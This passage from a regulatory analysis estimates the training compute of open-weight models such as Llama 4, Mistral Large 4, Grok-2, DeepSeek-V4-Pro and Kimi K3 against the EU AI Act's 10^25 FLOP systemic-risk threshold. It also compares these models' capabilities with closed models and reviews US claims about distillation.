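| Muse Spark Open | 42 | 40 | None | Impossible to tell, perhaps above |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 | 14 | None | Impossible to tell, perhaps above |
| Mistral Large 3 | 39 to 41 | 41 to 43 | None | Probably below |
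| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128, if dense | 13 | None | Impossible to tell, perhaps above |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 to 52 | 32 to 34 | None | Impossible to tell |
| Grok-1 | 79 | 21 | None | Probably below |
| Grok-2 | About 115 | 14 | None | Probably above |

### Meta

Meta reports that it used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold, and estimates based on its hardware agree with that figure. It is the only model in the table that an outsider can place above the threshold without guessing. Meta would have to convince the Commission that a model from 2024 is no longer advanced enough to belong in the class if it wanted the model excluded.

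The 70B model from the same family is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, at 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP for 15.6 trillion tokens. Its model card gives 7.0 million H100 hours, which would imply between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP at the 38% to 43% utilisation that Meta measured for the larger model. But Meta did not report utilisation for the 70B run, and the token-based estimate does not depend on it. By that estimate, Meta would have had to add about half as much compute again after pre-training to reach the threshold.

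#### Llama 4 and its teacher

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold*, Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, but both use only 17 billion for each token. Meta's model card lists about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, so pre-training took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick.

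Meta also distilled both models from a third, Llama 4 Behemoth. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* reports that Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and was still in training when the other two came out. Training it on 6 trillion tokens would take more than 10^25 FLOP, so it is almost certainly above the threshold. But Meta has not released the weights, and a model that a developer keeps to itself is not on the EU market. Behemoth's training compute does not count towards Scout or Maverick either, because the guidelines exclude compute used to train a teacher model.

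However, Behemoth's predictions about Meta's training text seem to count as private synthetic data, so the compute used to run Behemoth as a teacher would count toward Maverick's total. Running Behemoth on one token takes about 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP, more than five times as much as training Maverick on it. If Meta had run Behemoth separately over all 22 trillion of Maverick's training tokens, that alone would have used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and put Maverick in the systemic-risk class.

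According to its announcement, Meta avoided most of this computation by training Maverick alongside Behemoth and reusing predictions that Behemoth was already making in its own pre-training. Meta says these predictions covered most of Maverick's training data, and it ran Behemoth separately only for additional data. The reused predictions were computed as part of training Behemoth, so the better reading is that the exclusion covers that computation. The separate runs do count, but if they covered less than half of Maverick's tokens, they added less than 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to at most about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training.

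Maverick is therefore probably below the threshold, though by a much smaller margin than its 17 billion active parameters suggest. The same is true of Scout, which could use about 10 trillion tokens of separate predictions from Behemoth before reaching the threshold. The AI Office would reach the opposite conclusion for Maverick if it counted the shared computation in full, and the guidelines do not cover this way of training. The question matters only if Llama 4 is on the EU market, which Meta could dispute because of the EU clause in its licence.

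#### Muse Glimmer

Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best models after Llama 4. It returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the model has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so it should meet the licence condition for the open-source exemption if it is outside the systemic-risk class.

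Muse Glimmer is dense, so training it takes more compute per token than training either Llama 4 model, and it would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 56 trillion tokens. Kumari's *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes three stages of training but doesn't give the number of tokens used in any of them. Meta pre-trained the model partly on outputs from its larger Muse Spark model, then trained it on longer and more agent-focused texts, and finally combined fine-tuning, further distillation and reinforcement learning.

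The first stage uses logit distillation, in which the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. As with Behemoth, producing those probabilities requires running the teacher. If the teacher had 42 billion active parameters, like the version of Muse Spark that Meta later released, and Meta ran it over every token, the compute per token would rise by nearly half. Muse Glimmer would then cross the threshold at about 38 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text for a model meant for a laptop, so Muse Glimmer is probably below the threshold, but Meta has not published enough to prove it.

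#### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, it has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. By the formula, a model of this size reaches the threshold at 40 trillion training tokens, almost exactly the number that Meta reports for Scout. If Meta trained Muse Spark Open on as much text as it used for Scout, which is 18 months older, pre-training alone would have brought the new model to the threshold.

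The formula leaves out two things that raise the estimate of the model's training compute. If each token took 13% more compute than the formula assumes, and a fifth of the total went to post-training, about 28 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the threshold. Meta promotes the model for its coding and multi-step reasoning, which developers usually build with a lot of reinforcement learning. Meta also added safety training for this release, which counts toward the total.

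Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), an Arabic news report, states, citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, that Meta built the open version released in October on Muse Spark 1.2, which it had been offering as a service. Under the lifecycle rule, the compute total therefore includes all the pre-training and post-training of 1.2.

Meta has published too little for an outsider to tell whether the model reaches the threshold. A full-size pre-training run like those Meta has done before would put the model at or above it, while one as long as Maverick's would put the model at around 6 × 10^24 before post-training. A full-size run seems somewhat more likely for a company's latest foundation model, but that is a guess about Meta's habits, without evidence from this run.

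Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that the model passed release criteria from Meta's scaling framework. Those criteria cover the dangers Meta chose to test for, and passing them does not affect whether the Act's presumption of systemic risk applies. Mint also lists Hugging Face among the places to download the weights, so the model is on the EU market unless Meta has kept Europeans out. The Act's later compliance date for older models does not apply to it. If its training compute is above 10^25 floating-point operations, Meta must already meet every obligation for systemic-risk models.

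### Mistral

Mistral is the only one of the three developers based in the EU. Its smaller models are easy to classify, but its larger ones are harder. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) lists 6.5 billion active parameters for that model, so Mistral would have needed to train it on about 256 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

#### Large 2 and Medium 3.5

Mistral released Mistral Large 2 on 24 July 2024. Willison, a programmer, found that Mistral's API already pointed to the new model, so Mistral was supplying it as a service from the start. It is therefore a legacy model if EU customers had access.

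Mistral said the model has 123 billion parameters but did not disclose how many tokens it was trained on. Because the model is dense, training it on about 13.6 trillion tokens would have been enough to reach the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Meta had used more tokens than that for the Llama model it released one day earlier. But Mistral was a much smaller company with far fewer chips, and it could have trained a good model of this size on 8 to 10 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 6 × 10^24 to 7.4 × 10^24 operations.

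Outsiders have mostly assumed that Mistral Large 2 crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide first published on Hugging Face, lists it with GPT-4o and Grok 4 as a model above the threshold, but gives no estimate or source. The guide is fair evidence of what well-informed people in the open-source community believed, but it cannot replace a token count or a number of chip hours, and Mistral has published neither. Whether Large 2 crossed the threshold is unresolved, though it probably did.

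Whether Mistral Large 2 exceeds the systemic-risk threshold will matter from August 2027, when the Act's extra time for legacy models ends. Even if the model is below the threshold, Mistral cannot claim the open-source exemption for it, because it released the weights under a research licence and requires a separate licence for commercial use.

The same problem arises with Medium 3.5, a recent model. heise's *Mistral AI* reports that Mistral published the weights on Hugging Face under a modified MIT licence. The model has 128 billion parameters. If it uses all of them for every token, it needs only 13 trillion training tokens to cross the compute threshold, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Each token would then have taken about two and a half times as much compute as a token for Mistral's flagship Large 4, which has eight times as many parameters. Medium 3.5 may well be more likely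 than Large 4 to belong in the systemic-risk class, despite its name and smaller total size.

#### Large 3

Mistral released Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model, in December 2025. Mistral reports that it has 675 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active, and that it was trained from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* (2025) lists about 39 billion active parameters in the language model and 2.5 billion in the part that processes images. The image part isn't used for ordinary text, so training would reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations at nearer 43 trillion tokens than 41 trillion.

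The number of chips gives a second estimate. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so 3,000 of them at 40% utilisation perform about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second and would take 98 days to reach 10^25. That falls to 78 days at 50% utilisation and rises to about 130 at 30%. DeepSeek's reported chip hours imply that V3's pre-training took 54 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of that length on Mistral's cluster would use about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for roughly 23 trillion tokens, which is believable for a model of late 2025.

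Mistral Large 3 is therefore probably below the threshold, though Mistral has not reported how long the training chips ran. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how much developers disclose, found no information on the model's training data and no technical paper.

Large 3 is also the only model here whose developer has stated a classification. On its legal site, Mistral classifies both the base and instruction-tuned versions as "General Purpose AI Model", without the words "with systemic risk". Mistral benefits from the lighter label and gives no compute figure to support it. But the label is still some evidence, because it agrees with the hardware estimate and Mistral risks a fine if it is wrong. If the label is right, Mistral can use the open-source exemption, because Large 3 has an Apache 2.0 licence.

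#### Large 4

Mistral offered Large 4 as a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the weights have been on Hugging Face since 29 October. Under the Act, Mistral probably placed the model on the market on 6 October.

Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters. Each token uses four of its 128 experts plus one that all tokens share, and the model card gives about 52 billion active parameters. With that many, training would reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations at 32 trillion tokens. If the 52 billion include an image component about the size of Large 3's, the language model has a little over 49 billion active parameters and would reach the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. Either total is more than twice what DeepSeek used for V3 and less than what Meta used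 for Llama 4 Scout.

The reported number of chips doesn't establish whether training exceeded 10^25 FLOP either. According to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026), Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators. If these were H200s running at 40% utilisation, a 54-day run would use about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and reaching 10^25 would take 77 days. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have more than twice the peak speed, so the same run on those would use over 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral offers a compressed version of the model for customers to run on Blackwell chips, but this doesn't show which chips it used for training.

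Mistral has not said whether Large 4 is a systemic-risk model. news.at found no classification in the company's documents, although Mistral did classify Large 3. Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier, but claims that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests of that kind. Mistral would have to assess this risk if Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, but the acknowledgment has no bearing on whether it is.

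Large 4's licence lets anyone retrain the model and use it commercially, but a firm that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. That restriction rules out the open-source exemption, so Mistral must produce full technical documentation even if Large 4 is not a systemic-risk model.

That documentation will help the AI Office more than anyone else. Annex XI of the Act requires providers to record the computational resources used for training and the training time for the authorities, but Annex XII doesn't require them to share either with firms that build on the model. A company that puts Large 4 into its product can ask Mistral for the compute figure, but the Act doesn't require Mistral to answer.

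### xAI

xAI has opened the weights of its older models some time after offering them as a service. It describes their training less fully than Meta does, but the weights and a few public remarks narrow the range.

xAI published Grok-1 in March 2024. Its release note gives 314 billion parameters, a quarter of them active for each token, which makes about 79 billion. Grok-1 would have needed 21 trillion tokens to cross, and xAI finished pre-training it in October 2023. Meta's Llama 2, from July of that year, had used 2 trillion. xAI would have had to train on ten times as much text as Meta in its first year as a company, so Grok-1 is very probably below.

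xAI released Grok-2's weights on Hugging Face in August 2025 without a compute figure, but the accompanying configuration file gives enough detail to count the parameters. The model has about 270 billion, of which about 115 billion are active for each token, because each token passes through two of the eight experts and a large shared block. Training would cross the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations at about 14 trillion tokens.

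In an April 2024 interview, Elon Musk said that training Grok-2 took about 20,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 15 days, and at 30% in less than three weeks. Large pre-training runs usually last much longer. Musk was speaking before xAI released the model, and the company may have used fewer chips or used them for only part of the time. But xAI would have had to use far less compute than his figure implies to stay below the threshold. Grok-2 is probably above it, and the evidence is stronger than for any other model whose developer has not published its total training compute.

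xAI could settle the matter with one number. Until it does, a firm that builds on Grok-2 should expect the AI Office to treat it as a systemic-risk model, with the deadline depending on whether xAI offered it in the EU in 2024.

Musk also said in August 2025 that Grok 3 would become open source in about six months. He had earlier said that its pre-training used ten times as much compute as Grok-2. If xAI publishes the weights, a precise estimate won't be needed to tell whether Grok 3 crosses the Act's compute threshold, since a tenth of its compute is probably enough.

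Not all of xAI's open-source releases are models. In July 2026 the company released about 844,000 lines of source code for Grok Build under Apache 2.0, after users discovered that the tool had been uploading their files to xAI's servers. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* describes Grok Build as a coding agent, a program that sends work to a model and acts on the replies. The release contains no weights, so it includes nothing to classify as a general-purpose model.

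## Released models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other mixture-of-experts developers

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, has two-thirds more parameters but took about a tenth of the training compute, because it uses only a small part of its network for each token. Most leading open-weight models since then have used this mixture-of-experts design, and many come from Chinese companies. The design lets developers train very capable models with less than 10^25 FLOP, though DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably took more.

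### Why compute follows active parameters

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates the token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes the token on its own and usually holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no computation on that token, and training on it doesn't change their parameters. Different tokens go to different experts, so all of the parameters get trained over trillions of tokens.

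Mixtral 8x7B, an early mixture-of-experts model from Mistral, has eight experts in each layer and sends each token to two of them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. It therefore takes about as much computation per token as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, but the chips that run it still need enough memory for all 47 billion.

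Extra experts give a model more room to store knowledge without adding computation per token. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, measured the benefit for *Kimi K2* (2025) by training small models that used eight experts and one shared expert per token and differed only in how many experts they could choose from. The models with more experts predicted text better. A model with 48 times as many experts as it used at once needed about 40% less compute to reach the same prediction error as one with 8 times as many.

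Those test runs took 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, thousands of times less than K2 itself, so the saving may differ at full size. Moonshot still relied on the result and gave K2 384 experts per layer, compared with 256 in V3, which left K2 with 54% more total parameters than V3 but 13% fewer active ones. The Korean developers of A.X K2 similarly raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion out of 688 billion, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

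A model's total number of parameters is a poor guide to whether it meets the AI Act's compute threshold. Kimi K2 has over a trillion parameters, but Meta used about twelve times as much compute to train a model with 405 billion.

### Which other savings lower the count

Training in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for V3, saves money but does not lower the FLOP total. More recently, DeepSeek prepared V4's experts for 4-bit numbers during post-training, and Moonshot did the same for Kimi K3 from fine-tuning onwards. If anything, lower precision raises the total, because developers can run more operations on the same budget.

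A better training method lets a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer FLOP. Moonshot trained K2 with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text). It reports that Muon does substantially better than AdamW, the usual choice, with the same model size and compute.

Better data has a similar effect. Moonshot trained an early version of K2 on Wikipedia text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions, which took about the same amount of training.

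Another model has to generate those versions, and that computation counts if the developer keeps the versions private. It can't have added much to K2's total. Even if a model as large as K2 had generated all 15.5 trillion training tokens, that would have added only about 10^24 FLOP.

Distillation saves the most in the count, because the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

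*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a digest of legal research, warns that definitions based on FLOP may not last as new architectures make training more efficient. The warning is fair, but the Muon optimizer and rewritten training data help every developer, including those far above the threshold. Mixture-of-experts designs matter more for classification because they make a model's advertised parameter count a poor guide to the training compute that the Act measures.

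### The estimates

The figures in the table come from the earlier formula (six operations per active parameter per training token), except the one for gpt-oss-120b, which is Epoch AI's.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active (billions) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) | Side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 | Below |
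| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 | 37 | 14.8, plus the extension for V3.1 | Slightly over 3.3 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 | Probably above |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 72 (dense) | 18 | 7.8 | Probably below |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 22 | 36 | 4.8 | Below |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 | 17 | None reported | None | Probably below |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 33 | 15.5 | 3.0 | Below |
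| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 33 | About 30.5, including K2's | 6.0 | Probably below |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | None given at launch | None | Probably above |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 | Probably below |
| GLM-5.3 | 744, if it shares GLM-5's base | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8, plus much more post-training | Impossible to tell |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5 | None reported | 4.9 | Probably below |

The formula gives a minimum because it leaves out attention and post-training. If these added as much to a model's total as they did for DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a formula estimate of 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP would mean the model had reached the 10^25 threshold. Models with estimates above 7.1 × 10^24 need a closer look, as do models somewhat below that figure that their developers are still training.

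For a release that isn't in the table, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the relevant numbers are the active parameters and the training tokens. Tramel (2026) lists both for flagship open-weight models up to February 2026 and marks those whose developers did not disclose them.

### DeepSeek

R1 and V3.2 are built on V3's pre-training run. Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the May 2025 version of R1 and 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2, somewhat more than the formula gives. DeepSeek would have to more than double the compute it has used on this family to cross the threshold.

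*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, each pre-trained from scratch in a separate run. V4-Flash is far below the threshold and would cross it only if DeepSeek added about three times the compute used to pre-train it.

V4-Pro is much closer to the threshold. The formula puts its pre-training at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below. The formula leaves out attention, and if the omitted operations added proportionally as much as they did for V3, pre-training alone took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The addition may be smaller because V4 has a new form of attention that compresses earlier text. But it would have to be less than a quarter of V3's to keep the model below the threshold, even without counting any post-training.

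The compute used in post-training is hard to count. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models from the same base, for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using example answers and then reinforcement learning. It then combined them into one final model through on-policy distillation. The final model generates answers, the specialists calculate the probability they would have given each token, and training moves the final model's probabilities towards theirs.

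DeepSeek could argue that the specialists are teachers, so the compute used to train them doesn't count. The AI Office could reply that the specialists and the final model are one model because they share a pre-training run. The annex supports DeepSeek's argument, because it excludes a teacher's training even when the teacher and the model under assessment are the same. The distillation step does count. Writing the answers, running a specialist over them and training on them takes about ten operations per active parameter for each token, so V4-Pro would use up the remaining 3% after roughly 600 billion tokens. That is a lot for post-training and may be more than DeepSeek needed.

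V4-Pro is probably above the threshold of 10^25 operations, mainly because of the operations that the formula omits, but DeepSeek has not published a total that would confirm this. The model came out in 2026, too late to get the extra time that older models have, so if it is above the threshold, all the systemic-risk duties apply to DeepSeek now. If a careful count by DeepSeek came out just below the threshold, there would be almost no room for further training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post by an Italian technology firm, mentions that DeepSeek had already given V4-Flash new post-training by August 2026. The same treatment could easily take V4-Pro over the threshold.

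V4-Pro-Max is DeepSeek's name for V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting, not a separate model. Computation used to answer users does not count toward the AI Act's training-compute threshold.

### Alibaba

"Max" has a different meaning in Alibaba's Qwen range, where it marks a separate, larger model whose weights Alibaba does not release. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max as available only through an API, with about a trillion parameters, and estimates that its training used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI grades this estimate Speculative, so it is weak evidence even about Qwen3-Max, and it is not evidence about the Qwen models that people can download.

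Qwen3-Max can still come under the Act, but as a closed model, and nobody should copy its estimate into a list of open-weight ones.

The downloadable model nearest the threshold is the largest downloadable version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024. It is a dense model with 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba reports training the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, which gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. To cross the threshold, it would have needed over a quarter more compute from other training. Fine-tuning usually took far less than that in 2024, so the model is very likely below the threshold.

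Alibaba then moved to mixture-of-experts designs, and training compute fell even though the models got larger. Epoch AI estimates 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the July 2025 reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which is consistent with training 22 billion active parameters on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for the Qwen3 family.

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Alibaba would have had to train it on about 98 trillion tokens to cross the Act's compute threshold, more than twice the longest run Meta has reported. Epoch AI's table lists it under its hosted name, Qwen 3.5 Plus, and lists its successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, as an API model, so readers cannot tell from the "Plus" label whether a model's weights are public.

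### Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, before the 2 August cutoff for legacy models. Pre-training took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 for K2 Thinking, a reasoning version released in November.

Epoch AI estimates that K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The increase over K2 makes sense if Moonshot continued K2's pre-training instead of starting again. AgentWiki, a community reference site, reports that Moonshot trained K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens of text and visual data. Training on those tokens in addition to K2's 15.5 trillion would take 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

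The compute for both runs counts toward the threshold because Moonshot did both. It is much less certain that K2.5 also keeps K2's later deadline, because the second run was about as large as the first, and a provider's claim to the earlier model's deadline is weakest in that case. Moonshot should treat K2.5 as a new model. A third run of the same size would bring the family to almost 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and post-training could then determine whether it crosses the 10^25 threshold.

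#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 (*Kimi K3*, 2026) and released the weights on 26 July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the model has 104 billion active parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Apart from Grok-2, no other mixture-of-experts model considered here has even half as many active parameters.

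With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would reach the threshold at 16 trillion training tokens by the formula. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for K2. To stay below the threshold, Moonshot would have had to train K3, which has three times as many active parameters as K2, on no more text than K2 and do almost no post-training. Moonshot promotes K3 for long coding sessions and other extended tasks, which developers usually train for with a lot of reinforcement learning.

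Moonshot claims that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. Because K3 is the largest open-weight model yet, Moonshot more likely used this gain to build a better model than to reduce compute. K3 should count as a systemic-risk model until Moonshot shows otherwise. It reached the market in the summer of 2026, so Moonshot has no extra time to comply.

### Z.ai

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5 in February 2026. The company reported 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 28.5 trillion training tokens. Those figures imply 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier GLM-4.7 used about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

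GLM-5 alone is probably below the threshold, but later versions could exceed it. According to noze, Z.ai built GLM-5.3, released on 14 August 2026, on GLM-5.2's base model and attributes the whole improvement to further post-training. If so, the two versions count as one model under the Commission's lifecycle rule, and Z.ai has to add up the training compute of both.

If GLM-5.2 was itself built on GLM-5, the family started at 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 13% for omitted operations brings this to about 7.7 × 10^24, which leaves 2.3 × 10^24 below the 10^25 threshold for all post-training since February. DeepSeek's post-training of R1 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, and the same share here would use most of the remainder in a single round. Z.ai has done several rounds, and it deliberately used more compute on post-training for GLM-5.3. The family may therefore have crossed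 the threshold between versions without a new pre-training run or a change in the number of parameters. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights whether it did.

### OpenAI and K2-Horizon

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 5 billion active parameters, the fewest in the table. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP looks surprisingly high for a model this size, since it would imply pre-training on about 160 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's model card, training took 2.1 million H100-hours, which is at most 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at BF16 peak speed and about 3.7 × 10^24 at 50% utilisation. All these figures are below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the model probably is too.

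OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025, three days after the cutoff to qualify for the extended deadline. Because it is a model without systemic risk, only the lighter duties apply.

Models with fewer active parameters have kept improving. K2-Horizon, a November 2026 model separate from Kimi K2, has 375 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion are active. By the formula, it would need about 72 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that it is the best or second-best open-weight model on most coding and agent benchmarks, although nearly all the models it was compared with have more active parameters. On one of these benchmarks, a banking customer-service test, it beat both GPT-5.6 models in the comparison. It was well behind on hard science questions. All of these results come from the model's developers.

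### How close these models are to the frontier

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and measures the gap between open and closed models by how much earlier a closed model reached the best open model's score. In May 2026, it found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025.

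Scores for single models have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. The average lag is more reliable than the gap between any two models.

The same table shows how loosely the scores follow training compute:

| Model | Version released | Epoch AI's compute estimate (10^24 FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
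| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched a closed model from three months earlier with an eighth of the estimated compute. That ratio is rough because most of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the estimated compute, a contrast that is harder to attribute to errors in the estimates. Of the two, only GPT-4 is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

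#### Government tests

Governments have focused on cyberattacks, where a capable open model is especially worrying because nobody can withdraw it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models. It tested them on narrow tasks, each needing a single skill, and on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through over many steps. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the ranges. AISI therefore put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months in earlier internal tests.

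AISI's comparison also covered DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matched older closed systems in the same tests and cost much less to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. DeepSeek similarly puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It found the model's cyber skills close to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months, and its overall capabilities close to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In its full assessment, CAISI describes GLM-5.2 as probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

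Extra post-training did not obviously close the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber in October 2026. A more alarming US congressional report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits (working attack code) about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. Both could be right, because building exploits is one skill and Epoch AI's figure averages several. The American developer also competes with Zhipu, whereas Epoch AI and the two government bodies do not sell models.

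#### What this means for the presumption

A model trained on less than 10^25 FLOP, and so outside the presumption, can therefore come within about half a year of the best closed models. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in December 2025, when it scored 146.5, about 7 points behind GPT-5.2. Kimi K2.5 did so a month later, if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right. GLM-5.2 may have done so too, depending on its post-training.

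It may still be right that these models fall outside the presumption. The Act defines systemic-risk models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and every independent measurement above puts the open models behind. A provider could argue that a six-month lag is long at the current pace and that its model never met the definition. The counter-argument is that a model that can do what a closed systemic-risk model did six months ago poses the same dangers, and that fewer of those dangers can be controlled once the weights are public. The Commission can designate such a model as systemic-risk, whatever its training compute.

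K3 and V4-Pro suggest the opposite trend, that compute may be starting to catch up with capability again in the strongest open-weight models. K3 is very probably above the compute threshold. By Moonshot's own account, K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models the company tested, but beats each of them on some coding benchmarks.

### The distillation claims

American politicians explain these results differently, saying that Chinese developers copied much of the capability. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Google and Anthropic both published reports on distillation in February 2026, which Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited in testimony to Congress that April. The committee issued another report on the day he testified, described in its *Select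 Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). Within days, the White House had accused China of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, MeriTalk reports.

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee reported after a joint investigation that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. According to the chairmen's foreword, federal investigations had shown that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies (intermediate computers that hide who is asking) to collect those models' answers.

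The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies use Chinese models and could explain why, but they may not know how DeepSeek or Moonshot trained them. For that, the committees relied on classified briefings and on American AI developers, who have a commercial interest in the answer. The foreword does not list any Chinese developer among those consulted. The claim that distillation took place is credible because several companies and agencies have reported it, but it is harder to check from outside whether distillation explains "much" of the progress.

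The Chinese developers have said less in reply. DeepSeek answered the accusation about R1 in the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It said that its pre-training data came from the web and might contain many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them deliberately. Early in 2026, months before the joint report, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, explained her company's progress by saying that a shortage of compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026).

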